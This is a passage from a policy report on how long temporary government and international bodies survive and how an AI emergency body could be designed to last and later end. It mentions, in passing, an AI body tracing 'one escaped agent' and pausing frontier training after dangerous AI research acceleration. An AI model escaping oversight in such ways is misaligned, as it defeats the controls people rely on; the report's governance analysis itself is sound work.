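Lewis instead followed 426 agencies, all created in 1946 or later, from their start to the end of 1997. By then 251 had closed. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, so the average termination risk was about 3.8% a year, more than ten times the rate in Kaufman's sample. If that risk were constant, about 82% of agencies would survive five years.

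Lewis has the better method, because he could count short-lived agencies. But the two studies also cover different agencies. The older agencies in Kaufman's study had already survived until 1923, and all the agencies he studied were inside departments, which may have protected them. Lewis accepts that agencies created since 1946 could be less durable than earlier ones. But he suspects that people mostly remember the early agencies that still exist and forget those that closed, such as the Grain Futures Administration.

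In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of termination was about 67% higher when the sitting president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both.

Wars raised an agency's risk of being closed to about two and a half times the peacetime level, because presidents reorganise the government to fight them. An emergency can therefore lead presidents to close agencies as well as create them. If an AI crisis got worse, the president might replace a body set up early on with a stronger one, as Roosevelt did with two of his boards after Pearl Harbor.

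### The age of greatest risk

Older theories differed on when an agency is most vulnerable. According to one, agencies gain supporters as they age, so the newest are in the most danger. Another implied that the danger grows with age, because the politicians who create an agency protect it at first but eventually lose power.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern. Politicians learn how good an agency is mainly from rare, visible failures such as scandals or disasters. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, they wait for more evidence before they act. Few agencies close at the beginning. The risk of closure then rises as failures accumulate, and later falls because the remaining agencies have mostly avoided serious failure.

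They tested this on Lewis's data after removing the agencies meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 had closed. The risk of closure peaked at about five years. After allowing for politics, war and other influences, the odds that an agency would close in its fifth year were about twice those in its first.

The evidence for a peak in risk at exactly five years is weak. The estimated risk in the second year was just as high, and the difference between the first and fifth years is only borderline significant at the lenient 10% level. Models that force the risk to follow a smooth curve put the peak between five and 12 years. The article gives five years in its summary and 12 in its conclusion. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the theory that agencies are most at risk when they are new.

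Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government had a large budget deficit, even though politicians usually say they are closing agencies to save money. Closing an agency has immediate costs, such as severance pay and concessions to the agency's supporters, and another agency often has to carry on the work.

An emergency body might not follow this pattern. The Super Intelligence Force, which has no reported budget, would cost little to close, and a crisis could expose a body's failures within days. By Carpenter and Lewis's reasoning, both factors would make the risk of closure peak earlier, but their data cannot confirm this because the agencies they studied were meant to last.

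### Renamed and merged bodies

These results depend on what researchers count as a closure. Lewis treated an agency as surviving if it only changed its name or moved intact to another department. If its name, location and functions all changed, he counted it as closed, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere.

Counting closures can hide whether an agency's work continued. Congress abolished both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service in the mid-1990s. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, but most of the National Biological Service's staff and functions moved to the United States Geological Survey.

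The effect is easiest to measure for international organisations. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist. But 61 of those had a successor that took over at least some of their functions, and another 40 had merged with or joined another organisation. Excluding the 61 with successors lowers the share to 28%, and excluding the other 40 as well lowers it to 21%.

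Eilstrup-Sangiovanni has good reasons for the higher figure of 39%, since she counted a succession as a death only if the organisation's membership, mandate or function had changed significantly. That figure is relevant to whether a particular organisation will last, but it is too pessimistic as a guide to whether anyone will still do the work. When the International Refugee Organization dissolved in 1952, for example, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees continued many of its activities.

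### International organisations that exist but do little

Of the 218 closed international organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 22% ended within ten years of their founding and 51% within twenty. They lasted 23 years on average. She warns that this average is not the life expectancy of an international organisation, because hundreds of others were still operating. Eleven of the 24 founded before 1900 were still active in 2015.

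Many closures came during the world wars and other political upheavals. Security organisations closed more often than average, and governments tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific organisations closed less often, and when they did, a new organisation often took over similar work. An AI body that tests models or collects incident reports may therefore last longer, or be replaced more readily, than one that has to hold rival governments to a pause.

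Larger and more important organisations seem to last longer. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) identified only 21 major organisations that had died since 1815, and found that major organisations dissolve at a considerably lower rate than minor ones.

An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations since 1950 into three groups. About 52% were alive, meaning that they held at least one meeting a year and made some progress towards their stated goals. Another 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open and maintained some activity but fell well short of their goals. The remaining 10% were essentially dead, with no meetings and no visible activity.

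Gray's 10% and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39% contradict each other less than they seem to, because Gray studied only economic organisations, over a period that excludes both world wars. The two also treat transformations differently. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a later policy brief (Gray, 2026), describes the conversion of one European economic organisation into the OECD as a change in a continuing institution. Under Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's rules, it would probably count as a death followed by a succession.

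Inactive organisations can also revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, stopped meeting in 1994 and did not meet in full again until 2012. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni generally counts an organisation as dead after ten years without activity. She says that most of those she classified this way stayed inactive, but a few may only be dormant.

An emergency body that governments build in advance would have little to do between crises, so anyone counting its meetings and reports might mistake it for a zombie. Gray points out that a dormant organisation can cheaply preserve its legal authority, expertise and contacts until governments need them again. Regular drills could show whether an AI body was dormant in this useful sense. If developers still answered its calls and sent people who could make decisions, it would be ready even if it had published nothing for years.

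### Bodies created to be temporary

Lewis included some agencies that were designed to be temporary and found, as one would expect, that their termination risk was about 3.7 times that of other agencies. But there were probably no more than 26 of them, judging by how many agencies Carpenter and Lewis later removed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out bodies intended to be temporary, such as the Allied councils that governed occupied countries after the Second World War.

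None of these studies therefore gives a typical lifespan for a temporary body. The cases below are only illustrations, chosen because they are famous or convenient, so their average lifespan would not be representative.

| Body | Intended lifespan | Actual lifespan | What happened to its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board, 1917 | The war | About 17 months | Mostly ended a month after the armistice |
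| Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), 1948 | The Marshall Plan, a time-limited programme of American aid | 13 years | Became the OECD in 1961, with a broader mission |
| European Coal and Steel Community, 1952 | 50 years, set by its treaty | 50 years | Passed to other European institutions |
| Federal Energy Administration, 1973 | A couple of years | Still open after almost three years | Expanded from the oil embargo to energy independence |
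| International Y2K Cooperation Center, 1999 | Until shortly after the date change | 13 months | Ended on schedule |
| UN Ebola mission, 2014 | The emergency | Ten months | Passed to the World Health Organization |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | 120 days, unless extended | Still open after seven weeks, in early December | Not yet known |

The Y2K centre and the War Industries Board each had a task with a clear end, and both closed soon after it. The OEEC and the Federal Energy Administration outlived their original purposes because governments found new ones for them. When Marshall Plan aid wound down, the OEEC's members kept meeting, although they achieved less. According to Gray, those meetings gave them a place to negotiate what the organisation should do next.

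The American energy agency's purpose changed more quickly. Officials created it to deal with the Arab oil embargo, but the government then adopted the much larger goal of ending the country's dependence on imported fuel. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) compared the agency to a militia that had become a standing army. The article argued that federal agencies never go away, so the magazine had reason to choose a striking example.

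The work of an AI emergency body could expand in the same way. It might begin by tracing one escaped agent and end up supervising how every developer tests its models. That could be a sensible response to what the body learned or a way for its staff to keep their jobs, and observers could not tell which from how long the body lasted.

### A body that lasts a few months

Annual termination rates are a poor guide to how long a body with an end date will last. At a constant termination risk of 10% a year, a body has only about a 3% chance of closing within 120 days. But the Super Intelligence Force's risk on day 120 depends mainly on whether Susie Wiles extends it, and averages from agencies without an end date do little to predict that.

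The shortest-lived bodies may also be missing from the data. Lewis took his agencies from the United States Government Manual, which omits many small offices, and he excluded purely advisory bodies. He also used calendar years, and the shortest lifespan that Carpenter and Lewis recorded was one year, so their figures cannot distinguish a body that lasted six weeks from one that lasted ten months. The Council on Economic Policy, which was created in 1973 and absorbed by another board about a year later, is near the limit of what such records can capture.

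Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's rules exclude other kinds of emergency body. She required at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat, so an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not qualify. She also left out bodies created by existing international organisations, which excludes the UN's Ebola mission. An earlier study she cites found that such offshoots ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate than organisations founded directly by states.

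Counting formal closures also misses bodies that stay open after developers have stopped answering their calls. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency effectively dead, but they count only formal closures, partly because they think effectively dead agencies are rare. Such agencies may be more common among temporary bodies, since officials can wait for the end date instead of going to the trouble of closing one.

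A better study would start from the orders and agreements that create emergency bodies, so that it included those that lasted only weeks. It would record each body's lifespan in days, its planned end dates, any extensions, and who took over its work. It would also record the last date on which the body did its job. For the Super Intelligence Force, that might be the last time a developer sent it a warning early enough to be useful.

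## Which design features help a temporary body survive?

Founders can choose a body's legal basis, funding, staff and leadership, though not who wins the next election. Three studies have estimated how these design choices relate to survival.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, returned to the American agencies from his earlier work, with a slightly revised sample of 423. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 organisations that President Franklin Roosevelt's government created between 1933 and 1936. These are closer to emergency bodies, because their founders set them up hastily during the Depression. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, sampled 150 international organisations from 1815 to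 2014. Of these, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and nine had merged into another organisation.

None of these studies can prove that a design feature made a body last longer. Founders may give the best protection to agencies that already have powerful supporters, and those agencies might have lasted anyway. Lewis accounted for an agency's function and the politics at its creation, but he had no measure of how much support the agency had. Debre and Dijkstra claim only to have found a relationship.

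Lewis's model estimates the logarithm of an agency's lifespan, so his coefficient of 0.49 for agencies created by statute means that they typically lasted about 1.6 times (e^0.49) as long as otherwise similar agencies. The table converts his other coefficients in the same way.

| Feature | Typical lifespan compared with similar agencies | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 times | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
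| Budget requests bypass normal White House review | 4.1 times | About 60%, against 20% |
| Law requires members from both parties | 3.2 times | More than twice as high |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 1.5 times | About 35%, against 25% |
| Regulates companies or individuals | 2.6 times | About 48%, against 25% |
| Run by a board or commission | Half | About a third as high |

### Statute or executive order

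The simplest explanation for why a statute helps a body survive is that closing an agency Congress created normally takes another law, while a president can usually cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature.

The New Deal organisations give it less support. The eight that began with an executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the rest. But when Boin and colleagues controlled for other features, neither a statute nor an executive order had a statistically significant effect. With only eight organisations in that group, they could easily have missed a real effect.

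A body without a statute can also be closed at will by the official who founded it. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, created a task force on intelligence reform in April 2025 and closed it the following February, according to Associated Press' *Gabbard ends intelligence reform task force after less than a year* (2026). She said it had always been temporary. Its staff returned to their agencies, where they were supposed to continue its work.

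A statute protects a body's legal existence better than its capacity. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by law in 2018, and it still exists, but it lost about 1,000 people, roughly a third of its workforce, after President Trump returned to office in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reported a White House announcement in November 2026 that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more. In September, about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearances. An AI body that lost its experts this way could take a year or more to recover, even if its founding law stayed the same.

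### Money and staff

A president who cannot abolish a body may still be able to cut its funding. American agencies normally send their budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president and can reduce the requests before Congress sees them. The 39 agencies in Lewis's data that bypassed this review lasted much longer than the others. However, they included government corporations and some of Congress's own offices, which had other protections from the president. Having a separate line in the federal budget made no measurable difference to how long agencies lasted, so control over the money seems to matter more.

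A body's staff can defend it as well as do its work. Debre and Dijkstra found that international organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a termination risk about 89% lower than smaller ones after 1945, and about 77% lower over the whole period studied. Only four of the larger organisations in their sample were terminated, three of them, including the League of Nations, because of the Second World War or shocks of similar gravity.

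Experienced staff may help an organisation survive by brokering compromises between members, finding new work for it or looking for money elsewhere. When the United States said in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for larger contributions from other governments and kept operating.

The causation could also run the other way, because governments hire more people for organisations they intend to keep. Some organisations' size may also have been misjudged, because exact staff numbers were missing mainly for those that had failed, and the researchers classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. An organisation that failed early may have left fewer records. However, the researchers checked older yearbooks and found that most organisations stayed on the same side of the 50-person threshold for as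 long as they existed.

Flexible treaty rules, taken together, had no significant effect on how long organisations lasted, although Debre and Dijkstra had expected them to help. These rules were loosely worded mandates and provisions that let members amend the rules, withdraw or decide by majority vote. Majority voting was the partial exception, since organisations that used it were more likely to die in their early years but less likely to die after roughly ten.

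### Leaders and their distance from the president

A board can represent several interests and preserve knowledge when one member leaves, but it may be slow to decide, and nobody is clearly responsible for defending it. In Lewis's data, boards did badly unless they had other protections. Fixed terms and a rule requiring members from both parties more than made up for the disadvantage, although only 23 agencies had such a rule.

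Lewis argues that these protections keep an agency's policies from swinging with each new president. Congress changes its views more slowly, so it has less reason to close an agency that stays near the middle. He assumed this link because nobody has a common measure of policy for hundreds of agencies. But agencies with party-balance rules tend to last longer even though the rules do not make them legally harder to close, which gives his explanation some support.

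As in his earlier study, an agency's termination risk was about two-thirds higher once the White House had changed party. The protective features were still associated with lower risk after he accounted for this, but they never protect an agency completely. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* points out that rules against firing commissioners are only one part of independence, and that agencies differ in how much political pressure they can withstand.

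The New Deal study suggests that some of these features help only later in a body's life. By its estimates, having a board made closure about 2.4 times as likely after four years but less than half as likely after ten, with the effect reversing at around 6.5 years. Placing an organisation outside the existing bureaucracy similarly raised the risk of closure until about 5.5 years and reduced it afterwards.

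One plausible reason is that a new body needs a patron before it needs independence. A department can lend it staff, and a president can make others cooperate with it. Later, the same closeness makes it look like the previous president's project. In one analysis, closeness to the president reduced the risk for the first 4.4 years and increased it after that. But a different measure of closeness showed the opposite pattern, so this result is too fragile to rely on.

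The New Deal organisations also closed for reasons other than a change of party. More than half lasted 12 years or less, and so closed before Republicans controlled either Congress or the White House. A president may close bodies he created when he reorganises the government or no longer needs them.

### A clear task and people who will defend it

A clear task helps a body start work but also makes it easier to see when the work is over. The New Deal's relief organisations, which dealt with the worst poverty and unemployment, had a lower risk of closure than other organisations at first and a higher one after nearly five years. They lasted 8.1 years on average. Debre and Dijkstra likewise found some evidence that international organisations with one specific task became more likely to die as they aged, compared with those with broad purposes.

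The founders of an emergency body may want exactly this. But if the emergency is likely to outlast a president's term, the body needs people outside it who would notice its closure and complain. None of the studies measured this directly. The closest evidence is that New Deal organisations which redistributed money or advantages between broad social groups had a termination risk about 73% lower than those concerned with the machinery of government. One likely explanation is that the redistributive organisations had beneficiaries who would object to losing them.

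### Two bodies, almost 90 years apart

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) and the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) were close to opposites in design.

| | RFC | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress, 1932 | Executive order, 2021 |
| Money | Large funds outside annual appropriations | Support from the Department of Homeland Security |
| People | Its own lawyers and financiers | Officials and outside experts with other jobs |
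| Leadership | A board dominated by one chairman | A board |
| Main beneficiaries | Banks, railways, farmers and manufacturers | Anyone who could learn from its reports |
| Outcome | Planned for two years, closed in 1957 | Lost its outside members in January 2025 |

President Herbert Hoover asked for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) during the banking failures of the Depression. According to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*, he wanted it to wind down after two years. Roosevelt, who replaced Hoover in 1933, found it extremely useful because it could lend billions of dollars without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money. Its borrowers and their representatives also had good reason to want it kept. It lent about $40 billion over two decades.

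The RFC's chairman, Jesse Jones, ran it until 1945 and survived two attempts by Roosevelt to remove him. He also attracted exceptional staff. When Roosevelt wanted to expand aircraft production in 1940, the RFC already had lawyers who could devise a way to pay for the factories. An RFC subsidiary built plants and leased them to manufacturers, and by the end of the war it owned 10 to 12% of the country's industrial capacity.

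This independence had drawbacks. Jones decided where enormous sums went, with little oversight, and he insisted on negotiating the major deals himself, which slowed the defence programme before Pearl Harbor. A Senate investigation later exposed favouritism in the RFC's lending. The corporation had survived one change of party in the White House, but after the next, in President Eisenhower's first year (1953), Congress ended its power to make loans. It formally closed in 1957.

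The CSRB investigated major cyber incidents, including a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service. It had no subpoena power. In late 2024 it began to examine how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that his memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the board lost its non-government members as part of a wider effort to cut costs. The department told the dismissed members they could reapply, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese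 Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

The inquiry was at an early stage. Its interview notes would remain, but the board lost people who knew how to run an inquiry. A dismissed member said in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that the board had taken a few years to settle how it should investigate. A former member expected any new members to start from scratch.

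Two cases are too few to show which feature mattered most. The Depression and the war also gave the RFC far more to do than its founders had expected. But the CSRB shows that a body can be eliminated even when it has no determined opponent. An official ended every advisory committee at once, and nobody with enough influence got the CSRB exempted.

Members of Congress have since tried to create more durable boards. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If a law established such a board, a department at least could not abolish it by memo.

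### Does enforceable power lengthen a body's life?

Power could help a temporary body survive because people come to depend on a body that uses it. For example, a company that has spent money on complying may want its competitors to face the same rules. Power could also cause the body to end sooner, because the companies it restrains have money, lawyers and allies in Congress that they can use to oppose it.

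Lewis's figures favour the optimistic view, since regulatory agencies were almost twice as likely as others to survive 50 years. But his category covers all agencies with regulatory functions, whatever their emergency powers, and Boin and colleagues found no significant advantage for regulatory organisations. Among international organisations, those with stronger institutions, such as ways of settling disputes or enforcing decisions, were about 81% less likely to be replaced, but not significantly less likely to die outright.

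The National Recovery Administration shows how enforcement power can threaten a temporary body's survival. From 1933 it oversaw codes on wages, prices and competition, and businesses could be prosecuted for breaking them. A poultry company convicted of violating one took its case to the Supreme Court, which struck down the system in May 1935. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation faced less political opposition because it mostly handed out money.

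On balance, enforceable power probably helps a body survive if its legal basis is sound and it does something useful for the companies it regulates. A power to order AI pauses is a hard case because its benefits would be spread across the public and might be invisible, since people can't observe a disaster that was prevented. Its costs would fall on a few very rich companies that could calculate them precisely. Sharing warnings is likely to win more support, because a bank or hospital that avoids an attack knows what it has gained.

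### Industry money and independence

Industry funding might free an AI body from presidents and congressional budgets. The proposals modelled on Finra, Wall Street's industry-funded regulator, would use it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes the dangers of such funding. The paper, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, draws its closest comparison with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, so an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers.

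To protect the public, Finra has more public representatives than industry ones on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change until the board no longer puts the public first. A member might start hoping for a job at a company the board oversees. Public members would still hold the majority, but that majority would protect the public less well.

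Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Developers currently decide whether evaluators may see a model, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result might not see the next model. Because expertise is concentrated in the companies, evaluators may also be assessing a future employer.

Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate three jobs. Only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Any agreement would tie several years of funding to access, including to models a company uses only internally, so the company could not quietly withdraw either. Conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers would make evaluators less dependent on the developers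 for their next job.

These are good proposals, but if the outside money comes from the government, the body is again exposed to the president and Congress. A compulsory levy on frontier developers might be the best compromise. Congress would set the rate, and every developer would have to pay it, whatever the body said about its models. Congress could still repeal the levy, and companies would lobby for that, but no single developer could cut off the money.

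### An AI body that has to outlast a president

Suppose a temporary AI body opens in 2027 and has to survive the arrival of a new president in January 2029. To be safe, its founders want it to last four years. Lewis's model gives a rough idea of how much the body's design might affect its chances of lasting that long.

In the model, the chance that an agency lasts at least t years is 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / 1.39), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of μ starts at 2.26 and changes with each feature. For example, being temporary lowers it by 1.50, and a statute raises it by 0.49. For a temporary body with a single head, authorized by executive order, μ is 0.76 and the chance of lasting at least four years is about 33%.

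| Temporary body | μ | Chance of lasting four years |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, board without other protections | 0.07 | 17% |
| Executive order, single head | 0.76 | 33% |
| Statute, single head | 1.25 | 46% |
| Statute, board with fixed terms and members from both parties | 2.15 | 71% |
| Statute, single head, regulatory function | 2.19 | 72% |
| Statute, single head, budget that bypasses White House review | 2.66 | 82% |

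These percentages are illustrations, and the order of the designs is more informative than the exact numbers. They are calculated as if every association in Lewis's data were causal, and only about 19 of the agencies behind the estimates were temporary. The New Deal results also suggest that the protected board would be weaker in its first few years than the table implies.

The Super Intelligence Force has almost none of the protective features. It has no statute and no reported budget, and its leaders have other jobs. The government's voluntary testing of new models is in a similar position because it depends on an executive order, and the next president could end both in a day. National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order gives part of the testing work to the depleted CISA.

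A more durable body would be authorized by statute, funded by a levy on developers and staffed by at least several dozen permanent employees. It would start under a single director who could reach the president quickly, because a new board might spend the first crisis arguing over its procedures. The director's fixed term should run past January 2029, although that will help only if the courts enforce it. If the emergency lasted more than five years, Congress could put the body under a bipartisan board.

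A temporary body's first job should be one companies want done, such as passing warnings between developers, banks and hospitals. If Congress also creates a power to order pauses, it might be wiser to give that power to a separate department and let the body recommend when to use it. Stopping a training run would then take a little longer, but a political fight over one pause would be less likely to destroy the warning system.

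If Congress doesn't pass such a law before the next emergency, the body would have to start under an executive order and use its first months to win supporters who could persuade Congress to make it permanent or at least extend it past the election. It should also arrange from the beginning for another agency to receive its records and contacts. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) found that legal arrangements or assets carried over to other institutions in 21 of 26 cases where a major international organisation ended. The CSRB had no such arrangement, and much of what its members knew about running an investigation left with them.

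## How can an emergency body be made to end?

A founding statute, secure funding and committed staff help a temporary body survive, but they can also keep it open after the emergency is over. If the body can order companies to stop work, its founders need to plan how that power will end.

Officials may use the power against people they dislike. Healy (2024) warned a Senate committee that a president could easily use a sanctions law against American citizens, though it was meant for hostile states and terrorists. Presidents have read such laws loosely. Deeks and Eichensehr report in *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* that President Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela in 2015, and that one of his senior officials then said the country posed no threat to national security. A president who could pause AI training might find a reason to use that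 power against a developer whose chief executive had criticised him.

A long pause could also protect the companies that were ahead when it began, because they could keep selling their finished models while nobody was allowed to train a better one. People may also get used to the arrangement. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) worries that repeated votes to extend an emergency weaken the sense that such powers are for extraordinary crises.

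If the danger is real, ending a pause too early could be worse than any of this. A good rule for ending therefore has to make it hard to continue out of habit, while still allowing continuation for good reasons.

### Do crises leave government permanently larger?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* that some of the powers a government gains in an emergency outlast it. In his account, the public demands action in a war or a depression, and the government takes on new powers and staff. It gives up some of them afterwards, but it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Officials defend the new programmes, as do the groups that benefit from them, courts have accepted new precedents, and voters expect more of government. The next crisis therefore begins with a larger government. Critics and supporters call this a ratchet, after the device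 that turns in only one direction.

It is hard to tell how much of a government's growth after a crisis would have happened anyway. Suppose a government employs 100 officials in some field, expands to 300 in a crisis and cuts back to 150 afterwards. If it would have grown to 140 without the crisis, the crisis explains only 10 of the 50 extra officials.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make this objection about presidential power in *Accommodating emergencies* (2003). They think long-term changes in technology and population explain its growth better than emergencies do, and they point out that individual rights have also expanded. Their main complaint is that the theory identifies no mechanism that would let power rise but stop it from falling. In a later article, *Emergencies and political change*, they add that lasting change can be good, because a crisis can free a government from arrangements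 that no longer work.

The War Industries Board closed within two months of the armistice, which is evidence against a simple ratchet, in which emergency bodies outlast their emergencies. But people who had worked with the board revived its methods in the 1930s, so the case does not clearly support the opposite view either.

### How a renewal rule failed

The National Emergencies Act shows how the details of a law can create a ratchet. In the 1970s, senators discovered that four national emergencies were still in force, according to the Cato Institute (2022). The oldest was President Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, and the two most recent were President Nixon's, over a postal strike and the balance of payments. The act, passed in 1976, ended all four. New emergencies would expire after a year unless the president renewed them, and each house of Congress would meet every six months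 to consider ending them.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If every senator votes, 34 of them can sustain the veto and keep the emergency in force.

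In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell short. In 2026 both houses passed a concurrent resolution against the war in Iran under a different law, but the administration ignored it as not legally binding, according to *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026).

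Congress can give a president a power by simple majority, with his signature, but it needs two-thirds to take the power back if he vetoes the repeal. This difference is at least part of the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule could not find. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the result "a one-way ratchet" during the 2025 argument over Trump's tariffs (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

The six-month reviews did not help much. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020), Congress seems to have read the requirement as permission to vote rather than a duty. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one had become law (Greene, *National Emergencies Act*, 2025). That one, Public Law 118–3 (2023), ended the Covid-19 emergency on 10 April 2023, about a month before President Biden had already planned to end it.

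The yearly renewals have become a formality. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, after militants took American hostages in Tehran. Iran released them in January 1981, but the emergency is now 47 years old. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extends it for another year in four short paragraphs, on the grounds that relations have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. A separate Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, but the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* still lists it as in effect.

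The same list is also evidence against a general ratchet. Presidents declared 29 emergencies under the act before 2001. By June 2026, 22 of these had ended, six were still in force, and the status of one was unclear. At least five of the 22 ended only when, or after, a newer emergency covered the same subject, but others, such as those over South Africa and Panama, ended without a replacement. Emergencies under this law do end, but nearly always when a president chooses. If an AI body could be used against a president's opponents, ending it should not depend on the president.

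### Fixed terms, sunset clauses and judges

The Roman Republic limited how long an emergency leader could serve. In a crisis, one of its two consuls could name a dictator, who held supreme command for no more than six months and was supposed to resign sooner if he finished the task. The custom held for roughly three centuries. Then Sulla, backed by an army, took the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar later held it for life.

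Ackerman thinks it would be odd to replace experienced elected leaders with a temporary dictator just when things are hardest. But an emergency body for AI could borrow part of the idea by having a director who serves six months, cannot serve again, and does not choose when the emergency starts. Someone outside the body would still need to enforce the term limit.

A sunset clause puts a time limit on the power itself, and its effect depends largely on who can renew that power. The National Emergencies Act has a sunset clause, but the president can renew an emergency alone. Under H.R. 3908, a bill in the U.S. Congress, an emergency would instead lapse after 20 working days of each house unless a joint resolution approved it. This avoids the *Chadha* problem because Congress could end an emergency by not approving it, so the president would have nothing to veto.

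In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin urges Congress to use its current opportunity to pass such limits. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises his proposals as short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by courts. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump could veto the reform.

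Courts can also end an emergency measure by finding that the emergency that justified it is over. In 1921 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld emergency rent control in Washington, and three years later he wrote the opinion that undid it. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* explains that Holmes treated the existence and length of an emergency as questions of fact.

That principle is attractive, and it does not depend on politicians giving up power. But three years is a very long time in AI, and Deeks and Eichensehr note that courts often defer to presidents on national security. Court review also requires a plaintiff who keeps pursuing the case. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit over the Fable 5 order once the government lifted the controls, so no judge ruled on them. Court review is therefore more useful against a long pause than one that lasts a few weeks.

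### Ackerman's rule, applied to an AI pause

Ackerman starts from the same default as H.R. 3908 but makes each renewal harder. The executive can act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later two-month extension 80%. He designed this "supermajoritarian escalator" for terrorism, where the main power at issue was detention without the usual evidence.

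Suppose a president pauses frontier training on 1 March 2027 because a developer's AI research is accelerating dangerously. Congress is in session, and the first extension is for two months. The table gives the votes needed if every member votes. The last column illustrates what legislators might reasonably ask.

| Period | Support needed | House | Senate | What the body might have to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
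| 1–8 March | President alone | None | None | It has stopped the run and secured the evidence |
| 8 March–8 May | Majority | 218 | 51 | The danger is credible |
| 8 May–8 July | 60% | 261 | 60 | Outside tests support the claim |
| 8 July–8 September | 70% | 305 | 70 | Safeguards are progressing, and the pause is still needed |
| From 8 September, every two months | 80% | 348 | 80 | Nearly everyone can see the danger |

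By September, 21 senators could end the pause. Ackerman expects this to make a president use the power more mildly from the beginning, because the president will soon need the opposition's votes. The governing party would also find it harder to campaign as the country's saviour. Legislators who dislike the emergency could vote for it in March and against it in July without looking careless.

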